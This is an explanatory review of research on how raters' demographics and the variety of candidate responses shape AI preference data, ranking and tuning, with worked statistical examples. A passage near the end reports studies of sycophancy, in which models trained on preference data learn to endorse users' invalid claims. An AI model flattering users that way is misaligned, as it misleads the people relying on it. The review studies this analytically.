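
Ali and colleagues estimated 70 differences, and the table lists all the significant ones. Each has a p-value of 0.01 or less. Chance alone would produce fewer than one such result in 70 on average, so most of them are probably real. Germans and Americans did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities, and liberals and conservatives did not differ significantly on toxicity. But the study could easily have missed differences because some groups were small. The sample included 138 Black participants, 94 people aged 51 to 60 and only 28 Hispanic participants.

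People within each group also disagreed about toxicity. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. It was 0.38 among women, 0.38 among men, and between 0.33 and 0.44 within each of the white, Black, liberal and conservative groups. None of these groups had a shared standard of toxicity that a developer could adopt.

Ali and colleagues also report that raters of the same response gave it different scores in 85% of cases. This figure makes disagreement look larger than it is, because any difference on the five-point scale counts. If three raters all hesitate between "Agree" and "Strongly Agree" and each picks one at random, their scores will differ 75% of the time.

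With about three raters per response, the study can compare groups only on average. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a design that allows much closer comparison. The same 123 Americans each judged 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into giving an unsafe answer. They answered "Yes", "No" or "Unsure" to questions about harm, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of policy. The researchers removed 19 raters for careless work, such as giving every conversation the same label, which left 21 to 25 in each of the Asian, Black, Latine and white groups and 13 multiracial raters, 104 in total.

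They then measured agreement within each racial group. Latine raters scored significantly higher than the others on inter-rater reliability, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance. White raters scored significantly higher, and multiracial raters significantly lower, on two measures of how strongly raters converged on the same answer. How united a group looks depends partly on the measure, because some agreement can occur by chance. If the members of a group each call 90% of conversations safe at random, they will usually agree, but only by chance.

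Even DICES can't measure a racial gap on one conversation precisely. With 23 Black and 25 white raters and evenly split opinions, the gap has a standard error of 14 percentage points. Estimates over the whole dataset are much more precise. In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that no single demographic characteristic in DICES explained more than 1.7% of the variation in raters' judgements of the same conversation.

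### What a gap between averages means for one person

Suppose two equal-sized groups score a response out of 100. The first group's average is 60, the second's is 50, and the standard deviation within each group is 25. That much disagreement is realistic, since the standard deviation was 26 when PRISM's participants rated how important it was for a model to reflect their values.

The overall average is 55, and each group's average is five points away from it. The share of the variance that group membership explains is

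$$\frac{\text{variance between groups}}{\text{total variance}} = \frac{5^2}{5^2 + 25^2} = \frac{25}{650} \approx 4\%$$

The other 96% is variation among people in the same group.

Now pick one person at random from each group. On average, the first scores the response ten points higher than the second, but the difference between two such people has a standard deviation of about 35 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, the person from the first group gives the higher score with probability

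$$\Phi\left(\frac{60-50}{\sqrt{25^2+25^2}}\right) = \Phi(0.28) \approx 61\%$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. In the remaining 39% of pairs, the person from the group with the lower average gives the higher score.

Knowing a user's group would barely help a developer guess that user's score. Guessing 55 for everybody gives a typical error of 25.5 points, and guessing 60 for members of the first group and 50 for members of the second reduces it only to 25.

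The difference between the groups becomes clearer when researchers average over more people. With ten people from each group, the first group's average is higher 81% of the time, and with a hundred from each, it is higher 99.8% of the time. A survey can therefore easily detect the ten-point gap, even though the gap is nearly useless for predicting one person's opinion. Assuming that a group's average describes each of its members is called an ecological fallacy.

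The ten-point gap in this example is 0.4 standard deviations. The significant differences that Ali and colleagues found range from about 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations when their odds ratios are converted by a standard method. For the largest difference, a random member of the higher-scoring group would give a higher rating than a random member of the other group about 58% of the time.

### Predicting a judgement from a rater's background

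Researchers can test the value of demographic data by hiding some of a person's judgements and trying to predict them. Chen and colleagues did this with 1,309 PRISM participants who had each held at least four conversations. They took pairs of responses to the same prompt and predicted which one the participant had scored higher. Their basic model used the text of the responses, which models wrote them and where they appeared on the screen, but no information about the participant. It was right for 65.8% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

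Adding the participant's demographics and experience with language models lowered accuracy by 0.55 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.26 to 0.85. The method probably picked up accidental patterns in the people it learned from and applied them to others, so a more cautious method might not have lowered accuracy. But the result gives no sign that demographics would have helped much.

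Other personal information did only slightly better. The largest improvement was 0.13 points, or about one extra correct prediction in every 770 pairs. A participant's comments on other conversations produced this gain, as did how much the participant had liked each model elsewhere. Chen and colleagues gained 1.11 points by using a more flexible method that still used no information about the individual. Predictions of choices in PRISM therefore improved more from modelling general preferences better than from adding information about the person choosing.

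Chen and colleagues also found lasting individual differences in how much participants valued several features of a response, especially its length. On a common scale, participants' average weight on length was 0.23, and the standard deviation between participants was 0.17. If these weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of participants preferred shorter responses.

When Chen and colleagues split each person's conversations in half and estimated these weights separately from each half, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of 0.02. Simulations with lasting differences between people of the size they had estimated produced similarly low correlations, so this result doesn't contradict the finding that such differences exist. Six conversations are too few to measure one person's preferences. A test on PRISM can therefore show that demographics are a poor substitute for a long record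 of someone's ratings, but not how well such a record would work.

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the follow-up to PRISM, reached a similar result with new conversations. The researchers invited 530 of the original participants back after two years. Each person talked with four versions of a language model without knowing which was which. One was an ordinary model. The researchers tuned a second on the pooled preferences of all PRISM participants, and a third on those preferences together with a learned representation of each individual. They gave the fourth a written description of the participant, which contained only demographic information for some people and also included a summary of earlier preferences for others.

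Participants preferred both tuned models to the ordinary one and to the one with the written description. The individually tuned model was only marginally better than the one tuned on pooled preferences. Adding a summary of someone's preferences to the demographic description made little difference. People's tastes may have changed in the intervening two years, which would make any personal record less useful. The study may therefore understate the value of recent information.

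In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o play each participant, using that person's detailed PRISM profile. As a group, the simulated participants ranked the four versions in broadly the same order as the real ones did. But they were poor at reproducing individual judgements, falling far below the benchmark of people's own consistency.

Research on offensive language shows the same contrast between individuals and groups. In the earlier studies that Wang and colleagues cite, including two by Orlikowski and colleagues (2023 and 2025), demographic information helped in some settings but had little effect or did harm in others. Wang and colleagues suspected that researchers had often looked for the benefit at the wrong level.

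To test this, Wang and colleagues used DICES and two other datasets, D3CODE and POPQUORN, and had language models predict whether a given rater would call a text offensive. Some models saw only the text, and others also saw the rater's demographic profile. They measured balanced accuracy, which gives offensive and inoffensive texts equal weight, so guessing scores 50%. Without further training, the models averaged 58.7% from the text alone and 58.9% with the profile. With training, they averaged 58.3% and 58.0%, respectively. When the trained models also had to reason explicitly about the profile, their accuracy fell to 56.5%.

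The profiles were more useful for estimating what share of raters would call a text offensive. For models without further training, the typical error in these estimates fell from about 44 percentage points to 36 when the models were given the profiles and reasoned about them. For trained models, it fell from about 35 to 27. For estimates of the share within a single demographic group, the error fell by only two or three points.

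Wang and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing each judgement into three parts: the general reaction to the text, a shift associated with the rater's group, and a part specific to the individual. Demographic information can help a model estimate only the first two. For a single person, the individual part is so large that it hides any improvement from this information. In an average over $n$ people, the variance of the individual part shrinks to $1/n$ of its original size, and the improvement becomes visible.

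But part of the gain for the whole population may have little to do with real group differences. A model that sees only the text can't tell raters apart, so its estimate of the share who object tends to be close to 0% or 100%. Giving it many different profiles makes its answers vary, and this alone could bring the estimate closer to the true share in a divided population. Wang and colleagues were somewhat surprised that profiles also improved the models' direct estimates of the general reaction, which shouldn't depend on the individual rater. Shuffling the profiles among the raters would be a useful check, because the answers would still vary but the profiles would no longer be matched to the right raters.

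### When small average differences matter

Two groups can differ widely in their opinions even when group membership explains little of the variance. The offensiveness study found that, across its three datasets, no single demographic characteristic explained more than 6.2% of the variation in judgements of the same text. But if 62% of one group and 38% of another, equally large group call a text offensive, group membership explains only about 6% of the variance, although the two groups would reach opposite decisions by majority vote.

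Rates of agreement can be just as misleading. Wang and colleagues found that raters from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than raters from different groups. Suppose 60% of one group and 50% of another call a comment offensive. Two people from the same group agree 51% of the time on average, and two from different groups agree 50% of the time, so a ten-point gap in opinion produces a one-point gap in agreement. For two groups of equal size, the gap in agreement is the square of the gap in opinion, so a 3.1-point gap in agreement could result from a gap of about 18 points in opinion.

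Averages over many prompts can also hide a difference that is concentrated on a few of them. For example, a minority might make up a tenth of the raters and score responses exactly as everyone else does on 19 prompts out of 20. On the remaining prompt, its members might give a response 40 points on average while everyone else gives it 70. The average gap between the minority and the majority over all the prompts would then be only 1.5 points. Even on the prompt where they differ, the pooled average would be 67, so a developer who saw only that number would not know that the minority rated the response much lower.

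Wang and colleagues give an example from D3CODE in which most raters did not find a text offensive but a Japanese rater did. Their model correctly predicted the Japanese rater's response because the subject is historically sensitive in Japan. A rater's nationality may be the most useful information for predicting their response to this text, even though knowing that a rater is Japanese helps very little with most texts.

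The groups that a text concerns may also deserve more weight than their numbers would give them. Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026), in *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks*, argue that when raters disagree about whether a post is toxic, it may be right to prioritise the group that the post targets, because its members have more at stake and may recognise an insult that others miss. On this argument, how a rater's identity relates to the content is what matters. An analysis that only compares groups' overall ratings can't detect that relationship.

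Under this proposal, someone must still decide whose view represents the targeted group, because its members will disagree among themselves. The proposal also relies most on the scarcest data, which are a group's ratings of texts about itself. Gupta and colleagues note that many combinations of a rater's group and a targeted group make up only about 1% of the data in toxicity datasets. To estimate how a group reacts to texts about itself, researchers would have to deliberately recruit more of its members and show them those texts.

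Recording raters' demographics is therefore much more useful for auditing a model than for personalising it. In an audit, a developer can check whether a particular group finds the model's answers on a particular subject unacceptable. Demographics are a weak basis for personalisation because a user's own requests and ratings are more direct evidence of what that user wants. Small differences between groups may also persist in trained models, since models trained on different groups' ratings behave measurably differently.

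### Lasting disagreement and rating noise

Variation within groups comes both from people with settled, opposing views and from people who would answer differently if asked again. If most of it were inconsistency, group membership would explain a larger share of the variation in settled views than the figures suggest.

A fifth of the repeated ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues found in PRISM differed by at least 15 points. If errors follow a bell curve, a rough estimate is that each score has a random error with a standard deviation of about 8 points, or a variance of about 70. In the example with two groups, the variance within each group was 625, so this much noise would account for about 11% of it. Removing the noise would raise the share of variance that the groups explain from 3.8% to 4.3%. Even if half of the variance within groups were noise, the groups would explain only about 7%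 of the remaining variance.

This estimate is probably too low. Some participants' scores jumped by 50 points or more, which is more than a bell curve would predict. Both scores also come from the same study, so the data don't show how people would have answered on another day. But the noise would have to be many times greater for group membership to predict one person's views well.

Chen and colleagues tried to separate participants' lasting preferences from those that changed between conversations. For most of the features they examined, the variation between conversations was at least as large as the lasting differences between people. Not all of this variation is noise, since someone may reasonably want a long answer about immigration and a short one about dinner. The reasons participants gave for their choices were much more stable. When the researchers split each person's conversations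 in half, the importance ratings for each reason correlated at 0.55 to 0.76 between the halves. Some of this stability comes from how people use the rating sliders, since some always place them high. After the researchers removed each person's general tendency to score high or low, the correlations were 0.29 to 0.54.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) studies HateXplain, a hate-speech dataset in which three people labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal and highlighted the words that justified their choice. The raters disagreed on about half of the posts. In the test data, 43% of the disagreements were between "hateful" and "offensive", with nobody choosing "normal".

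When two raters chose different labels, they still highlighted many of the same words, which suggests that these disagreements did not come from careless reading. On average, both raters highlighted 59% of the words that at least one of them had highlighted. For pairs who chose the same label, the figure was 57%, and the difference was not significant. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still chose different labels. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that raters often noticed the same thing but had different thresholds for calling it hateful.

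The highlighting is good evidence against careless reading, but it doesn't show that the thresholds were stable. A rater who is unsure where offence becomes hatred might highlight the same insult on two days and label it differently each time. HateXplain has no demographic information either, so it can't show whether people from different backgrounds have different thresholds. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that three raters per post aren't enough to separate real differences in threshold from noise.

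## Do the answers on offer hide disagreement?

Raters can only show a preference if at least one of the responses on offer satisfies it. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, while others would want secular comfort, such as a reminder that healing takes time. If a model writes four secular replies, a religious rater still has to pick one. Her choice might show that she likes a warm tone, but not that she wanted her faith mentioned.

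If all four replies are equally secular, secularity cancels out of the Bradley-Terry formula, so raters who disagree firmly about religion will make choices that look like indifference or noise. Recording each rater's religion won't fix this, because believers and non-believers choose from the same narrow set of replies.

A rater who dislikes every response can show it in PRISM by scoring them all low, or in CoVal by adding a criterion that none of them meets. In Community Alignment she can show it only through an occasional written explanation, so the variety of the responses matters a great deal.

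### What people chose and what models wrote

Zhang and colleagues compared the choices of the 15,000 people in their survey with 21 language models' answers to the same 60 everyday prompts, to find out how often ordinary responses leave out people's preferences. The comparison used two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study.

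The first dimension runs from traditional values, such as religion, family ties, deference to authority and national pride, to secular-rational values, such as reason, individual autonomy and openness to social change. The second runs from survival values to self-expression values. Survival values put economic and physical security first and go with low trust and tolerance. Self-expression values include environmental protection, gender equality, acceptance of foreigners and a say in public decisions.

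The researchers chose these two dimensions after a smaller study with about 200 people in each country. Participants judged responses to ten prompts and wrote their own preferred responses to four more. These two dimensions divided people the most out of the four value dimensions considered, so the researchers used them for 70% of the prompts in the main survey.

Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, wrote all the responses in the survey. Each prompt had four responses. Three were hand-picked, with two at opposite ends of a dimension and one balanced, and the fourth was the default answer. For example, a traditional answer to "Help me talk to my mom" might stress respect for a parent, while a secular-rational one might stress the user's right to make her own decisions.

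For each prompt, a participant scored 1 for choosing the secular-rational answer, 0.5 for the balanced one and 0 for the traditional one. The researchers averaged these scores to place each person on the first dimension, and did the same for the second. In every country, most people were near the middle, but many leaned clearly towards one end or the other. Inglehart and Welzel's dimensions separate countries on questions about God or abortion, but they hardly separated them on requests for travel tips and writing help.

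The researchers then collected the models' own answers to the prompts. GPT-4o classified which way each answer leaned by comparing it with the balanced answer that people had seen. It was 80% to 91% accurate on the hand-labelled survey responses, depending on the language and the dimension.

In English, nearly all the models leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values. Zhang and colleagues call this an algorithmic monoculture, in which many separately built models produce the same kind of outcome. The models leaned less strongly towards these values in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some moved towards traditional and survival values. When the researchers asked for an introduction to a paper on the importance of Wikipedia, Llama 3.1 8B emphasised civic engagement and inclusivity in English, but free access and saving time in Hindi.

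### What the 41% figure measures

According to the study, the models' English answers align with only 41% of people's preference scores. To calculate this, the researchers took the lowest model score on each dimension and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. The other 59% were more traditional or more survival-oriented than every model.

The main analysis leaves out every case in which a participant chose the default answer, so the 59% figure doesn't mean that 59% of people disliked what the models wrote. Participants chose the default answer 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, compared with the 25% expected from random choice.

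Zhang and colleagues had good reason to exclude these cases, because the default usually leaned towards secular-rational or self-expression values, so participants often had two answers from that end and only one from the other. But the exclusion also removed the choices of people who were happy with an ordinary model's answer. When the researchers put those choices back, scores shifted towards self-expression, but many people in each country still leaned towards survival values. Scores on the traditional versus secular-rational dimension stayed balanced.

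The exclusion also leaves very few choices per person. Of the 20 prompts each participant saw, about 14 concerned these dimensions, or seven each if the split was even. An American who chose the default 61% of the time would have about three choices left on each dimension. With so few, someone who picked at random could easily appear to have strong values. Suppose everybody picked at random among the three hand-picked answers, and the lowest model score was exactly 0.5 on both dimensions. With three choices on each, about 40% of people would score at least 0.5 on both, which is almost the published figure.

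Participants probably weren't choosing at random, since they favoured the default so strongly. But each participant's score is based on only three choices, while the models' scores average over all the relevant prompts and are much steadier, so the comparison exaggerates how much more varied people are than models. The comparison is good evidence that the models lean one way, but weaker evidence about how many people firmly want something else.

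A separate test avoids this problem because it uses only the models' answers. The researchers drew four answers from a model for each prompt, since raters usually see at most four, and checked which values appeared. On average across the models, 15% of these sets contained at least one traditional answer and 30% contained at least one survival-oriented answer. (The study also states that 60 to 80% of sets lacked such an answer, although these averages imply 85% and 70%.)

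Changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, did not reliably widen the range of values. A model can word the same advice in many ways.

### Generating responses that differ

The usual way to produce candidate responses is to draw each one separately. If a model gives a traditional answer with probability $q$ each time, the chance of getting at least one in four draws is

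$$1-(1-q)^4$$

For this to equal 15%, $q$ must be about 4%. Raising the chance to 60% would then take about 23 separate draws, far more than a rater would want to read. It would take even more if some prompts almost never produce a traditional answer.

Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling instead. The model writes all the responses together, so that including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. A short instruction beginning "Generate four responses that represent diverse values" was enough to do this. It raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented answer from 30% to 53%. The instruction doesn't mention either value, so the models were able to write such answers but rarely did by default. Even with the instruction, many sets still lacked one or both.

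Responses to "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" show the difference. When the researchers drew four answers separately from GPT-4o, all four began with "Of course!" and most asked what was on the user's mind. When GPT-4o wrote four together, one suggested that the user might need a break or some company, and another offered to talk through the task. A third recommended starting with just five minutes of work, and the last said that life isn't all about productivity. A rater's choice among the second four shows something about how she thinks people should use their time.

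### Can a model learn a preference from these responses?

Zhang and colleagues next tested whether the variety of responses affects what a model can learn. They took the opening prompts from PRISM, using 5,463 for training and 608 for testing, and prepared three sets of candidate responses. In the first set, Llama-3.3-70B generated each response separately. The second set contained PRISM's original responses, which came from 21 models. In the third, Llama-3.3-70B generated the responses together.

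A GPT-4o judge then acted as a rater who cared about only one thing. For each prompt, it chose the response that best expressed traditional values, for instance. The researchers repeated this for each end of both dimensions and used the choices to adapt two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They tried four methods:

- showing the model ten prompts with their chosen responses as examples
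- fine-tuning it on the chosen responses
- fine-tuning followed by DPO
- fine-tuning followed by group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the judge supplied the reward

Finally, the same judge compared each adapted model's answers with those of the original model. A win rate of 50% means the adaptation made no difference. The table gives the results for the 8-billion-parameter model with DPO.

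| Value the judge rewarded | Separate draws, one model | PRISM's original responses, 21 models | Written together, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

Using 21 models helped much less than having one model write varied responses, because the 21 models' responses mostly expressed similar values. Writing the responses together also helped with secular-rational and self-expression values, which models' responses already tend to express. When every response to a prompt is secular, the chosen one is barely more secular than the rejected ones, so the model can learn little from the comparison.

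Zhang and colleagues summarise the fine-tuning results as a rise from near chance to around 70–90%, but fine-tuning alone reached only 55–57% for secular-rational values, even with varied responses written together. Models did better with these responses than with PRISM's originals in 31 of the 32 combinations of value, method and model size. The exception was the smaller model learning survival values from ten examples, which scored 43% with the varied responses and 49% with the originals.

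The GRPO results are also hard to compare because the researchers adjusted the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, to stop models from collapsing. With a lower penalty, models trained on PRISM's originals answered "no" to almost everything. For the larger model and survival values, the weight was 0.4 with the separately drawn responses and only 0.05 with those written together, so the second model could move further from its starting point. The DPO runs in the table all used the same weight, which makes them better evidence that the responses themselves caused the improvement.

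### Varied responses and real preferences

The training experiment used none of the scores that PRISM's participants gave. GPT-4o chose the responses to train on and judged whether the training had worked. On 120 comparisons that the researchers labelled by hand, its accuracy was 86% on the traditional dimension and 78% on the survival dimension, with half credit when either GPT-4o or the researchers, but not both, called a tie.

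Zhang and colleagues reply that the experiment tests whether a model can learn this judge's preferences, so it doesn't matter if the judge sometimes misjudges a value. Their reply is persuasive for the cases where training failed. If training on separately drawn responses can't teach a model to satisfy one judge with a single fixed aim, it is unlikely to work better with thousands of people who sometimes contradict themselves.

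The reply is less persuasive for the successes, because a model's answer could win by naming a value without giving advice that reflects it. After the smaller model saw ten varied examples chosen for secular-rational values, the researchers asked it whether organic food is better than genetically modified food. The answer opened with a claim to a "critical and nuanced perspective" and used the phrase "As a critical thinker" twice, but its advice was much like that of the model that had learned from separate draws.

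The researchers who collected Community Alignment told the model not to open responses with phrases like "From Y perspective". Responses without such phrases can still caricature the perspective. A model's version of a traditional reply may not be what a person with traditional values would write or want to read, and only raters who hold those values can judge whether it is.

Zhang and colleagues picked the dimensions in advance, and for each survey prompt they looked for responses that were clearly distinct and equally plausible. This is a good way to find out whether people can disagree about everyday requests, but it may overstate how often they do. They answer that a method is inadequate if it misses two of the best-known divisions in human values, whatever other divisions exist. They acknowledge that their evidence for the new method is weaker, because they measured its benefit only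 on these two dimensions.

Researchers could use Community Alignment to test whether raters want the added variety. They could count how often raters chose the default response in the opening turns, and check whether the same people kept choosing it. If most raters consistently preferred the default, varied responses would still help identify the minority who wanted something else, but they would be a poor guide to how common that preference is.

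Another option is to use answers that people wrote. *CommunityBench* (2026) describes a benchmark built from Reddit comments. Its procedure removes near-duplicates, then selects comments that are relevant to the request but differ from one another and vary in emotional tone and popularity. Real comments are less likely to reflect a model's stereotypes. But an angry comment and a cheerful one can express the same values, and people who post on Reddit are not representative of the public.

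The 21 models in Meta's comparison included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in 2024 and early 2025, so the percentages may not hold for the models in use in late 2026. Jiang and colleagues (2025), cited by Zhang and colleagues, provide some independent support for the general finding. They collected 26,000 open-ended prompts from real users and found that different models often gave remarkably similar responses. Researchers could repeat Meta's coverage test on newer models with the published prompts and a judge, without another survey.

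### Do raters simply choose the response that agrees with them?

If one of the four varied responses matches a rater's opinion, she may pick it for that reason, and a model trained on such choices could learn to agree with everyone. Researchers call such agreement sycophancy when it is inappropriate, such as when a model endorses a false claim.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for this pattern in Community Alignment, Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF (Anthropic's early feedback dataset). They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each and kept those in which the user made a claim. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, then rated how far each response agreed with the user, on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation.

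| Dataset | Chosen response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap | Chosen response more agreeable, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 points | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 points | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 points | 52% |

In Community Alignment, the responses raters chose were hardly more agreeable than those they rejected. The contrast with Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF was sharpest when users made invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters. There, the gap in agreeableness between chosen and rejected responses was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but −2.3 in Community Alignment, where raters slightly favoured the less agreeable response. Two other graders also found the smallest overall gap in Community Alignment, and restricting its data to English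 didn't change the conclusion.

The responses on offer may again explain part of the contrast, but only a small part. In 70% of the Community Alignment pairs, both responses agreed with the user to the same degree, so the choice couldn't show whether the rater preferred agreement. Asking a model for diverse values evidently doesn't ensure that its responses differ in how much they agree with the user. If Community Alignment had as few of these ties as HH-RLHF and raters otherwise chose as they did, its gap would be about 3 points, still far below 10.6.

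The remaining difference could come from the raters, their instructions or the prompts. Chatbot Arena's raters are users comparing models, HH-RLHF used crowdworkers playing the part of a user, and Community Alignment used paid raters whose instructions mentioned their values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that representative raters and varied responses may help to capture preferences against inappropriate agreement, but their comparison can't separate these causes. Three of the researchers also helped to create Community Alignment, so an independent check would be valuable. They examined the raters' choices but didn't train a model on them, so their study doesn't show whether a model tuned on Community Alignment would flatter its users less.

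## How does the choice of raters change the result?

Offering varied responses helps only if the people choosing among them also vary. A developer collects ratings from a limited group of people, and their choices affect everyone who later uses the model. In their third PRISM case study, Kirk and colleagues estimated how the choice of raters affects people who weren't asked.

### PRISM's welfare experiment

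The ideal experiment would be to train a model on feedback from, say, 100 American men, and then measure how well it suits American women. Kirk and colleagues approximated this without training a model. They drew a random panel of participants, found which of the 21 existing models the panel liked best, and calculated how well that model would suit the wider population if everyone had to use it.

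The main analysis used PRISM's American sample of 230 people. Kirk and colleagues compared seven kinds of panel. Four were drawn from the whole sample, with 10, 20, 50 or 100 members. The other three had 100 members each, who were all men, all white, or all aged 45 and over. They drew panels of each kind repeatedly and scored every panel's favourite model for four populations: the whole sample, people who weren't men, people who weren't white, and people under 45.

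Kirk and colleagues used two welfare measures. Mean rating is the average score people gave a model's opening responses. The chance of being chosen is how often people scored the model highest in the opening turn when it was among the models they saw. Only mean rating assumes that everyone uses the scale in the same way. They ran the whole experiment once with each measure, using it both to pick the panel's favourite and to score the result.

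Two panels of the same kind can pick different models, so each kind of panel produces a range of outcomes. Kirk and colleagues compared these ranges using first-order stochastic dominance. Large panels dominate small ones if, for every level of welfare, they are at least as likely to produce that level or higher.

Suppose three models have mean ratings of 60, 65 and 70. Large panels pick them 10%, 30% and 60% of the time, and small panels pick them 20%, 40% and 40% of the time. Large panels dominate because they pick a model rated at least 65 in 90% of draws, compared with 80% for small panels, and the model rated 70 in 60% of draws, compared with 40%. If small panels instead picked the worst model only 5% of the time and the best 35% of the time, neither kind would dominate, because small panels would avoid the worst model more often while large panels would pick the best one more often.

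### Which panels chose worse models

Smaller panels were more likely to choose a model with lower average welfare. On average, about six members of a ten-person panel have rated any given model, compared with 63 in a 100-person panel. If ratings of a model have a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of its average rating is about 10 points in the small panel and 3 in the large one. With 21 models to choose from, a small panel can easily choose a mediocre one by chance.

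This result follows partly from the experiment's design, because the panel members belong to the population whose welfare the researchers measured. A panel containing the whole sample would always pick the sample's best model.

Panels drawn from a single group tended to lower the welfare of people outside it. For the American sample as a whole, representative panels of 100 raters dominated all-male panels of the same size.

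When Kirk and colleagues measured welfare across the whole American sample, all-white panels appeared to do better than representative ones, but they left non-white people worse off. The following invented ratings show how a panel with no non-white members can serve the whole population better than a representative one.

| | White people (70%) | Non-white people (30%) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
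| Model M | 75 | 60 | 70.5 |
| Model N | 68 | 66 | 67.4 |

M leads by seven points among white people but by only about three in the whole population, and noise is more likely to obscure the smaller lead. With 63 ratings per model and a standard deviation of 25 points, an all-white panel picks M about 94% of the time, compared with about 76% for a representative panel. The models picked by all-white panels therefore have a higher average rating across the whole population (70.3, compared with 69.7) but a lower one among non-white people (60.3, compared with 61.5).

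A larger representative panel wouldn't help the minority in this example, because it would pick M almost every time and non-white people's average would fall towards 60. Including a minority in proportion to its numbers doesn't protect it if the panel picks the model with the highest average.

### The best model won 45% of the time

No model came close to satisfying everyone. By the second measure, the American sample's best model had a 45% chance of being chosen when shown, usually alongside three others. Random choice among four models would give 25%. Kirk and colleagues point out that the chance of someone preferring this model to all 20 others must be lower than 45%, and conclude that a single model shouldn't be expected to satisfy a whole population.

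The 45% figure measures how often people preferred another model, but not how much worse the winner would be for them. Someone who scored the winning model 85 and another model 88 counts against the winner as much as someone who scored it 10. Several models of similar quality would also split the wins, even among people with identical tastes.

Kirk and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the experiment with the British sample, and again when they filled in estimates for models that participants hadn't rated. But they warn that the samples are too small to represent the population on unrecorded characteristics, so some apparent differences between groups may be noise.

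These results also don't show whether panels choose different models because their members judge the same answers differently or ask about different subjects. In the first case, a developer needs a wider range of raters, but in the second, a wider range of prompts might be enough.

### Age and the ranking of newer models

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a study with a much larger sample, in which 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom compared 28 models. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models, side by side, for at least three turns. The participant then said which model was better overall and on four specific qualities, or called it a tie.

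The raters' age changed the ranking most. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's magistral-medium-2506 came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it came fifth in the United States and tenth in the United Kingdom, while Google's gemini-2.5-pro came first in both countries. A developer who recruited mostly young raters could therefore have picked a different model from one who recruited mostly older raters.

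The cautions about PRISM's rankings apply here too, because Mistral's model had scores that overlapped with its competitors' and people chose their own topics. All three researchers work for Prolific, which has a commercial interest in showing that samples matter, but they released their data so others can check the result.

### Models tuned on one group's ratings

PRISM and HUMAINE show that different people pick different existing models. Ali and colleagues tested whether training on different people's ratings also produces different models. They compared women's ratings with men's, liberals' with conservatives', and white raters' with Black raters'. For each comparison, they used DPO to tune a separate model on each group's ratings, with equal numbers of ratings from the two groups. They repeated this with seven starting models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, all versions without the usual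 safety restrictions, and combined the results.

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rated the tuned models' responses for toxicity from 0 to 1 and for emotional awareness as yes or no.

| Ratings used for tuning | Quality scored | Difference between the tuned models | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's, compared with men's | Toxicity | −0.035 | 0.002 |
| Liberals', compared with conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 | 0.010 |
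| White raters', compared with Black raters' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 | 0.001 |

A difference of 0.049 in emotional awareness means that about five more responses in every hundred received a "yes". The toxicity difference is 3.5% of the full scale. Tuning itself affected toxicity much more than the choice of raters did. Tuning on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the gap between the models tuned on women's and men's ratings.

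The differences appeared only in the quality each model was trained on. Tuning on women's toxicity ratings instead of men's didn't significantly change emotional awareness (p = 0.86). Tuning on liberals' or white raters' judgements of emotional awareness didn't significantly change toxicity (p = 0.50 and 0.88). This is some evidence that choosing raters for one quality doesn't alter another, although the researchers checked only two qualities and could have missed small effects.

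Conservative and Black participants rated the original responses higher for emotional awareness, yet the models tuned on their ratings scored lower. One possible explanation is that these raters had a lower threshold and so rewarded some responses that GPT-4o-mini wouldn't rate as emotionally aware. Another is that GPT-4o-mini judges emotional awareness more like white and liberal raters do, which would give models tuned on those raters' ratings an advantage.

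The judge can't distinguish between these explanations because it applies one standard to every model. Its results can show that the models behave differently by that standard, but not that white raters' feedback makes a model seem more emotionally aware to Black users, or that men would find the model tuned on women's ratings less toxic. To find out, Ali and colleagues would need members of each group to rate both models' responses without knowing which model wrote each one.

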